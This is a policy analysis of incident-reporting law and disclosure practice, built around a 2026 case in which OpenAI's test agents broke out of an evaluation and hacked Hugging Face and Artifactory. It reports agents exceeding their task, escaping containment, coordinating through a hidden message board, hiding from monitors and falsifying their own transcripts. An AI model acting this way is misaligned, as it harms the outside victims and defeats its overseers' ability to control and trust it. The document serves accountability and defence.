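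Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it monitors models in training as they run, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. Both measures address late discovery, but companies still have to decide how quickly to report the incidents they find. On the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force said that immediate disclosure was "not optional".

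## What the law required to be reported

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that immediate disclosure was "not optional", but no US federal law clearly required it at the time. *AI Goes Off Script*, a Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) article by Fischer and Presta (2026), observed that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

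Several US states and the European Union have passed reporting laws for advanced AI. These laws mostly concern disasters, and the reports go to a government office, which may never share them with the public or network defenders. The Hugging Face breach is the best test case for these laws because so much about it is public. OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company's production systems, and OpenAI knew by 20 July that it was responsible.

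### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of "frontier models" (models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The four-part definition of a critical safety incident appears in *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

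| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No deaths or injuries |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far below the law's scale of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there were no deaths or injuries |
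| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, on two further conditions | Open to argument |

The breach fits the kinds of event in the law's definition of catastrophic risk quite well, since they include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the damage was much too small to qualify. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. That is probably why losing control of a model counts only if it injures or kills somebody.

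The remaining issue is deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which is some evidence that they had. A lawyer could call this an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an imaginary scorer rather than a person.

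The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. Their reading is closer to the wording, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skill, not deception or an attack on a real company.

The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to satisfy. They wrote that autonomous hacking increases the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The August findings strengthen the case for reporting somewhat, since about 700 agents joined the attack and none alerted a human. But the falsified records were small, obvious tests, and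 it would be difficult to show that they made a catastrophe more likely. The breach was probably not reportable in California, though the case for reporting it was stronger in September than in July.

State officials reached the same conclusion with less evidence. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings about the transcripts 16 days later. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't identify which condition the agency thought was missing. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

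### What a California report would have contained

Suppose the breach had qualified. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident, which takes the deadline to 4 August if discovery means 20 July. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, asks for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of the model

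OpenAI's first public post contained more than this (apart from the date) and appeared two weeks before the deadline.

The public would not have seen the filing, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act and Cal OES receives them through a confidential portal. From 2027 the agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incidents. The reporting section doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. California's data breach disclosure law, as KQED pointed out, applies to the company that was hacked, which in this case was Hugging Face.

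A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must report such an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Nothing in the Hugging Face breach would have triggered this requirement.

Agents took over Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, in late June, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Even if the law had treated the takeover as a critical safety incident, the report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the agents' access to Hugging Face ended.

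SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The misbehaviour OpenAI saw in May and June might belong in such a summary, but the summaries are confidential too.

### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

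On or shortly before 22 August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a change of direction, because OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, the legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left little more than a week to write and pass an amendment.

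No change to the reporting duty appears to have passed. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the nearest measures, two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other a state register of auditors. These laws might help the state check what a developer tells it, but they don't add to the incidents a developer must report. At the end of September, Newsom did not rule out calling a special session on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. He leaves office in January.

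Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, but he was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and he had told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

### The European Union's AI Act

In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This duty began to apply in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The breach happened weeks before that date, when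 the duty applied but nobody could yet enforce it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets more precise deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code. If the five-day period began on 20 July, a report on a cybersecurity breach was due by 25 July.

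It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, confirms that the company notified EU authorities but doesn't say when. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's own August report did not mention notifying any authority. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in contact with unspecified law enforcement and other government authorities.

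Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report, partly over whether the breach was serious enough. Fischer and Presta argue that it may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta's argument is weaker for OpenAI than for a company that hasn't signed the code, because the code sets a deadline specifically for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

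The other dispute is whether the Act's exemption for testing applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this applies when a model leaves a test meant to be contained. The Next Web adds that the reporting duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible.

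Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, supports this view. Sol powered only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. If the unreleased prototype had acted alone, the harm to Hugging Face would have been much the same, but OpenAI would have had a far better argument for not reporting it. A reporting duty shouldn't depend on whether a released model happened to be involved, especially as developers often test their most capable models long before they sell them.

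OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it was also unsure which incidents it had to report. In September the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although they had stolen nothing and nobody had shown any measurable harm. The same month a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a registry of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Officials may learn the same facts through informal contact, but it leaves no clear record of what the company reported and when.

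The AI Office can at least ask developers for more information. On 29 August it sent them its first formal requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as legally binding and as a step before formal proceedings. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. If the companies rely on the testing exemption in their answers, the Commission will have to decide how far the exemption extends.

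So far the EU process has mainly informed the AI Office. GovAI notes that the rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Other companies that ran Artifactory learned about the flaw from OpenAI's public update of 28 July, which EU rules did not require.

### The White House demand

Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Super Intelligence Force, in its demand of 9 October, also told developers to act quickly to remedy any harm. The task force can't make this a legal duty by issuing a statement.

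At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how labs should report their incidents to the government. The demand that labs disclose incidents had therefore come before any settled procedure for doing so. "Disclose" could mean calling an official or posting publicly, and a company that did only one could reasonably say it had complied.

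The companies still have good reasons to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI at the end of September, and OpenAI had spent part of the summer seeking government approval to release its most powerful model. A developer in that position is unlikely to ignore a White House demand just because no statute backs it. But such political pressure is unpredictable, and an outside victim can't rely on it if a company delays.

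### The federal practices of 16 October

The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their main contribution to disclosure is to define a "super intelligence control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

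This threshold is much lower than California's. Nobody has to be hurt, and Hoefer points out that an event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, as does the takeover of Artifactory in late June. The first unauthorised internet access in May probably does too. Under these practices, OpenAI would have had something to report more than six weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face.

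The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an operator or an attacker directed. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would not be a control incident, because people were telling Claude whom to attack. The agencies also exclude cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This distinction is sensible for studying how agents behave on their own, but a developer may not know in the first few days whether an attacker was involved, and so could be unsure what to report.

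Three of the ten practices concern reporting:

- **Affected parties.** The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
- **Government.** It should first make any reports that the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should explain why the agents acted as they did, not only which systems they got into.
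- **The public.** It should share details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

No other rules discussed here cover all three audiences. In July the first practice would have applied to the four outside services where OpenAI's agents had used other people's accounts. OpenAI said it was notifying the service owners, but it didn't mention giving them transcripts.

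The practices are voluntary, so their effect will depend on who adopts them. An article in National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may withhold the analysis that the agencies most want.

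A co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the agencies had written for labs and left out the organisations that agents attack. He is right that the document is written for labs, and a company like Hugging Face would find little in it about protecting itself. But the practice on affected parties is meant to help victims, and only developers and testers can carry it out. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, possibly with a second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

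### New York and China

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Both cut the reporting period to 72 hours, which would have made the deadline 23 July in the Hugging Face case. But they define a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, so their main effect is to shorten the deadline for reports that developers will rarely have to make. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident so far has clearly met the definition. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use, and warn that important findings could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

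China has had reporting duties since 2023, and Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two. A company that provides generative AI services and detects illegal content or misuse must "promptly" stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. A provider of deepfake technology must remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. These rules would apply more clearly to an espionage campaign by a model's users than to a breach that nobody had ordered, although officials might read "misuse" broadly enough to cover both. The institute's summary mentions informing the state but not warning victims or the public. The list dates from July 2025, so newer rules may go further.

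### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws require developers to make a judgement too early. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an incident only if it has already concluded that the incident involved deception or increased the risk of a catastrophe, but officials usually need the facts from a report to determine this. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, a developer could send a simple notice while dealing with the incident and a fuller account afterwards.

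GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case gives a practical reason for each of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses | OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to its maker in early July, but no law clearly required it to report its agents' behaviour |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The EU's testing exemption left the duty to report in doubt |
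| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI chose to invite investigators and agreed a narrow set of questions with them |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face published without knowing whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The investigators seem never to have seen the agents' earliest messages |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI faced inquiries from the attorneys general of California and Alabama after publishing |
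| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | OpenAI decided which fixes to make and how much to publish about them |

A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that reports. GovAI included one because, as Hoefer also describes, a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. OpenAI's account of 27 June, for example, shows that staff understood what the agents were doing and let the test continue. It is hard to decide how much protection to give. Preventing a regulator from penalising a company on the basis of its own prompt report seems reasonable, but protecting the company from claims by the people it harmed would leave them without compensation because the company reported.

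Some critics worry that new rules would lead companies to disclose less. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that regulations could leave government and industry less informed if they unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's long reports partly support this concern, since both disclosed far more than the law required.

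But other companies volunteered much less. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Meta had confirmed its own incident only after a news report. Arnold and Llerena argue that under a voluntary system, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A modest reporting duty that applied to all companies would reduce that disadvantage.

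Laseter's worry is more convincing when applied to the details of a law. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records doesn't have to report. Late discovery caused most of the delay in the visa and police cases, and a 15-day or 72-hour limit would not have reduced that part of the delay. A wider duty with heavy penalties could make this worse by giving developers a reason not to look. Reporting rules therefore need minimum standards for monitoring and keeping records.

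A practical objection to requiring a report of every case is that agents break small rules constantly, and a state office would soon stop reading the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them. That would work for patterns of behaviour, but not for a flaw that other attackers could use, because the maker of the flawed product and the affected organisations need to know about it within days.

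Companies will probably tell a government more if it keeps their reports confidential, but then the people who run vulnerable systems learn nothing from them. Arnold and Llerena would let governments pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies where appropriate. SB 53 permits Cal OES to send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and the section mentions no other recipients. If OpenAI had described the Artifactory flaw only in a California filing, Cal OES would have had no express power to warn the other companies that used the software.

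## How the reports compare with software vulnerability disclosure

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to report what its agents had done as well as flaws in Artifactory, the package store they had broken through. It reported the flaws through the usual process for disclosing software vulnerabilities, but no such process existed for the agents' behaviour. Both problems arose from the same tests in the same few weeks, so comparing how they were reported is a fairly direct way to see what the process contributes and where it falls short.

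### The Artifactory flaws

OpenAI reported the first flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July 2026, the day after staff found that agents had taken over the software. On 8 July agents got online again through a separate flaw. OpenAI wrote in August that it had disclosed to JFrog all the flaws described in its report and helped to check the patches, but it dated only the first notice.

JFrog published 13 CVEs for Artifactory on 27 July, 21 days after that notice. Its advisories page lists each one's severity (eight high, five medium), affected versions and fixed versions. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post from the same day, reports that OpenAI's models had found zero-days in self-hosted Artifactory. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, and it told self-hosted customers to upgrade. OpenAI named the product a day later, once customers could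 install a fix.

The warning then spread to people with no connection to either company. By 31 July the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) had issued a machine-readable notice, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), that linked to JFrog's advisories and OpenAI's post. By 3 August Tenable had added a test for the flaws, *JFrog Artifactory < 7.111.18* (2026), to its widely used security scanner.

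Twenty-one days is shorter than CERT/CC's usual 45 days and Google's 90. It exceeds Google's seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, although that limit may not apply when the only known attackers are a customer's own models on its own network. JFrog itself wrote that a maker who takes weeks to act on a zero-day gives "a gift to attackers".

Judging by version numbers, JFrog may have fixed some flaws well before it told customers about them. It fixed CVE-2026-65616, the closest match to the flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July, in version 7.146.27, while most of the other fixes it announced on 27 July came in 7.146.34. The gap between versions is larger for CVE-2026-65618, which JFrog fixed in 7.133.6, while most of the fixes announced that day for the same branch came in 7.133.27. Such early, unannounced fixes would be the "silent fixes" that CISA warns against.

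The July fixes also left out at least one flaw that the models had used. OpenAI's agents began exploiting CVE-2026-66384 on 9 July, and JFrog published it 34 days later, on 12 August. The fix came in the next versions after July's, so administrators who had promptly installed the July versions were still vulnerable. OpenAI may have found this flaw late in its investigation, but JFrog's July post read as though the fixes were complete.

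CISA's guidance asks software makers to say when a flaw has been exploited, but JFrog's entries for these flaws don't mention any exploitation. On 3 August, six days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had exploited Artifactory, Tenable's record still had its "exploit available" field set to false. The field may refer only to published attack code, but an administrator with many updates to install could still take it as a reason to delay this one.

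It was also unclear which of the 13 CVEs the models had used. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found that at least three of them credited OpenAI researchers, but neither company would confirm that these were the flaws from the test. OpenAI was still writing about one zero-day while JFrog mentioned several. OpenAI's August report said there were several and gave the CVE number of one, CVE-2026-66384. The missing details hardly mattered to administrators, who needed the newest version in any case, but people trying to judge the models' abilities wanted to know how hard the flaws had been to find.

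In an update on 5 August, JFrog praised the speed of the response, writing that OpenAI had been running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog didn't say which event. If it meant the 4 July outage, "fully patched" can only mean that the known flaws were patched, because agents were back online by 8 July.

Between 27 July and 28 August, JFrog published 43 CVEs for Artifactory and rated only the last, CVE-2026-82329, critical. No public information connects that flaw to OpenAI's tests, but it shows how quickly disclosure can move. JFrog published a fix and a workaround on 28 August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) on 1 September, and CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the next day.

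JFrog has since started requiring customers to log in to read its detailed release notes, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. Its security advisories are still public.

### The agents' behaviour beside the flaws

| | The Artifactory flaws | The agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the problem | JFrog | OpenAI, for the training, the test and the monitoring |
| Fix | A new version to install | OpenAI withdrew one model and changed its own systems |
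| Identifier | A CVE for each flaw | A number from a volunteer database |
| Deadline | 7, 45 or 90 days by custom | None by custom, and legal deadlines that rarely apply |
| Severity scale | A common 10-point score | Each organisation's own description |
| Neutral coordinator | CERT/CC, if needed | None |
| How others can check | Compare version numbers or run a scanner | Wait for a notice, or search their own test records |

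Responsibility was clearer in the Hugging Face case than in the incidents at AISI and Irregular, because OpenAI had both trained the models and run the test. But one of the most important warning signs, the agents' message board, was outside JFrog's responsibility. The agents built it with a login that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. They didn't need a software flaw, so JFrog had nothing to patch and the board would never have received a CVE. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosures, expects legal disputes to depend increasingly on how organisations establish authority, attribution and accountability when agents act on outside systems.

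The biggest difference is probably that there is no fix. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was to withdraw the prototype model chiefly responsible. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used this family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July, a day after announcing that it had deactivated the prototype, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. These steps should prevent the prototype from attacking anyone again, but they don't remove the behaviour from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a relative of Astra had also broken into systems during tests.

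A patch is also easier to check than a model's behavior. OpenAI could help JFrog reproduce each flaw and then confirm that the attack no longer worked. METR and Redwood couldn't run the prototype, and even with access they would have had to test a model that acts differently from one run to the next.

Developers also have less reason to keep an incident private for long when there is no patch to wait for. A general account of how a model behaved helps attackers much less than the details of a flaw, so once the victim has secured its systems, the developer has little reason to stay silent. Even when a flaw is still unpatched, a developer can describe the model's behaviour without identifying the affected software. OpenAI did this on 21 July, leaving out Artifactory's name until JFrog had released a fix.

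Several groups have tried to supply identifiers. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as Incident 1604 and the Medicare break-in as Incident 1707. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, gives each event a permanent number and requires a source with a verbatim quotation. These numbers help researchers and journalists tell cases apart. They are less useful to defenders than a CVE, because they identify past events, which an administrator can't look up in an inventory.

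*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to the databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which investigators need to work out the cause. Some of this material has since been published, including Anthropic's transcript of the PyPI run. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Such a record could help other organisations compare incidents, even if companies withheld the transcripts.

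Severity scores are imperfect for software too. Tenable gave CVE-2026-66014 a score of 9.8 out of 10, while a Spanish government record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), gives it 8.8. But Tenable lists the assumptions behind its score, so readers can see what might explain the difference. Each rating also covers only one flaw, so it can understate the damage an attacker could do by combining several. JFrog rated CVE-2026-66384 as medium, although agents had used it to try to plant their own software in OpenAI's test environment.

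Each organisation describes the severity of model behaviour in its own terms. OpenAI compared its other cases with the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach, AISI graded actions by their potential harm, and Services Australia rated the Medicare break-in by its impact. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* more systematically scores each of 44 incidents on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), and 25 of them involved both. These scores cover behaviour that a scale based on damage would miss, such as an agent falsifying its own records. However, someone has to judge what the agent knew, and Anthropic got that wrong in July despite having the full transcripts.

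Any scale should probably include the effort an attack required. JFrog's August update puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Such an attack is still alarming, but few criminals could afford to repeat it at today's prices.

OpenAI and JFrog dealt with each other directly and didn't need a coordinator for the software flaws. A coordinator for reports of model behaviour would have been most useful in the Irregular incidents, in which models from several developers seem to have attacked the same company. CERT/CC routinely coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect many software makers. METR comes closest to that role for AI, but it has needed an invitation from the developer each time. The voluntary reports that US agencies have requested since October might eventually give a public body enough information to act as coordinator.

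People outside OpenAI also had far fewer ways to check whether the behaviour affected them. The owner of a system that the agents might have entered mostly had to wait for OpenAI to get in touch, but other developers could search their own test records, as Anthropic did.

### How long each disclosure took

The table gives the main dates for three of the incidents and, for comparison, the first Artifactory flaw. "Detection" is the date the developer or tester noticed the problem. For the flaw, the affected party is JFrog.

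| Case | First action | Detection | Notice to affected party | Publication | First action to publication | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | 6–7 days |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 7–10 days | 7 days |
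| First Artifactory flaw | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July | 27 July | 31 days | 22 days |

In the Hugging Face case, ten days passed between 11 July and OpenAI's publication on 21 July. OpenAI was unaware that anything was wrong for the first eight days and took another to work out that its own models were responsible, so it published one day after making the connection. Anthropic said only that its earliest incident was in April, which is between 91 and 120 days before 30 July. AISI wrote that it had notified GitHub before publishing but didn't say when.

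The software flaw took the longest to reach the public after detection, even though its disclosure process was by far the most established. Most of the 22 days probably went on preparing and testing fixes, so the delay wasn't a failure of the process. Customers could act immediately when JFrog published. OpenAI's first post came out much sooner but gave readers less to act on.

In the two right-hand columns, Anthropic looks slow when the count starts with the first action, but about as fast as AISI when it starts with detection. The first count measures how long outsiders were at risk without knowing it, while the second measures how promptly the company disclosed the incident once it knew. The time outsiders spend unknowingly at risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors its models.

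Each count can also reward the wrong behaviour. Counting from detection can make a company look good even if it never searches its records. If the count starts at the first action, a company that searches thoroughly and finds an old incident looks worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and became public in September, which is a long delay, but few people would have heard of it if the company had stopped looking in July.

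Both starting points, the start of the attack and its discovery, are also open to argument. Forlini's timeline in Fortune has the attack starting on 9 July, which would make OpenAI's interval 12 days. OpenAI's report describes an agent using a Hugging Face user's exposed login on 13 May, 105 days before the report came out, but OpenAI treats that as earlier activity and not as part of the breach. If the discovery date was 27 June, when OpenAI's staff looked into an earlier alert, the company took 24 days to publish instead of two.

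Commentators often group together delays that measure different things. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, lists three in one sentence. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. All three delays may be too long, but they are different failures. The delay before the victim is told usually matters most, because the victim has a system to repair.

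### Manifold Security's ledger

The broadest figures on disclosure come from Manifold Security, a company that sells security products for AI. By 30 October it had compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results:

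- The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.
- Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of the incidents, or about 14 of the 59.
- They gave the exact model and version in 12 per cent, or about seven.
- They left 92 per cent of the "core details" of the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, at least partly undisclosed.

Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", which is a reasonable complaint on behalf of the victims. But Manifold counts from the first action, so the median includes the time before anyone at the company knew. It doesn't separate delay caused by poor monitoring from delay caused by reluctance to publish. OpenAI and AISI were far below the median in July and August, while Anthropic was above it because its tests had gone unexamined since April.

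The ledger also contains only incidents that became public. It omits incidents that companies are still hiding or haven't found, some of which will have very long delays, and it can include recent incidents only if someone disclosed them quickly. Both effects make the median shorter than the true figure. However, many of the long delays came to light because developers searched old records after July. One decision to search can add several old incidents at once, so the 59 cases aren't independent evidence of how companies behave.

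Counts of incidents also differ. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four developers between July and October. His own tally has more than 80 incidents, about half of which reached an outside party. METR counted 44 cases in which an agent deliberately went against its user's intention, whether or not an outsider was harmed. Because the totals depend so much on definitions, percentages from any one list deserve some caution.

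The figures on missing details are more convincing than the median, though "fully" is a strict standard. A company fails it by naming a model family without the version, or by explaining most of a cause but not all of it. Some of the missing details would have been of little use. OpenAI's prototype, for example, had no public name, and an internal version number would have meant nothing to outsiders. Manifold benefits commercially if AI companies look secretive, but its results match the cases in which Meta didn't confirm its model's name and OpenAI didn't name the model in Irregular's test.

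Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested CVEs as a reference point for what a disclosure should accomplish. He acknowledged that the match is imperfect and that agents' behaviour will be hard to standardise. He also thought companies should often contact the software's users before going public.

Manifold could make its ledger more useful by splitting the 70 days into the time before discovery and the time after it. Companies would first have to publish the date of discovery.

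## What defenders were told and what was withheld

Manifold counts every missing detail equally, but a security team needs some details much more than others. An attacker's internet address may go out of date within weeks, while an account of a common weakness can stay useful for years. The Hugging Face breach is the best case for comparing these kinds of detail, because the victim, the developer and several outsiders all published technical accounts of it.

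| Kind of detail | What a security team can do with it | What the public got after the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Search past logs for the same intruder | Hugging Face left them out of its public accounts |
| Patterns of behaviour | Write detection rules and look for the same weaknesses at home | A detailed timeline on 27 July |
| Flaws to patch | Install an update | JFrog's advisories on 27 July; OpenAI named Artifactory the next day |
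| Credentials to replace | Revoke them and check what they gave access to | General advice to all users on 16 July |
| Transcripts | Test whether its own monitoring would have caught the agents | Short excerpts in METR's report |
| Model identity | Check its own records of using that model | GPT-5.6 Sol named, the prototype not |
| Capability estimates | Decide how urgently to strengthen its defences | A chart in July, counts of agents and actions later |

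Hugging Face's advice on credentials was probably the most useful thing anyone published in the first week, and the company could give it without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI wrote in August that one agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and passed them to other agents. Those users deserved a private message, but any who followed the general advice would have made their exposed credentials useless.

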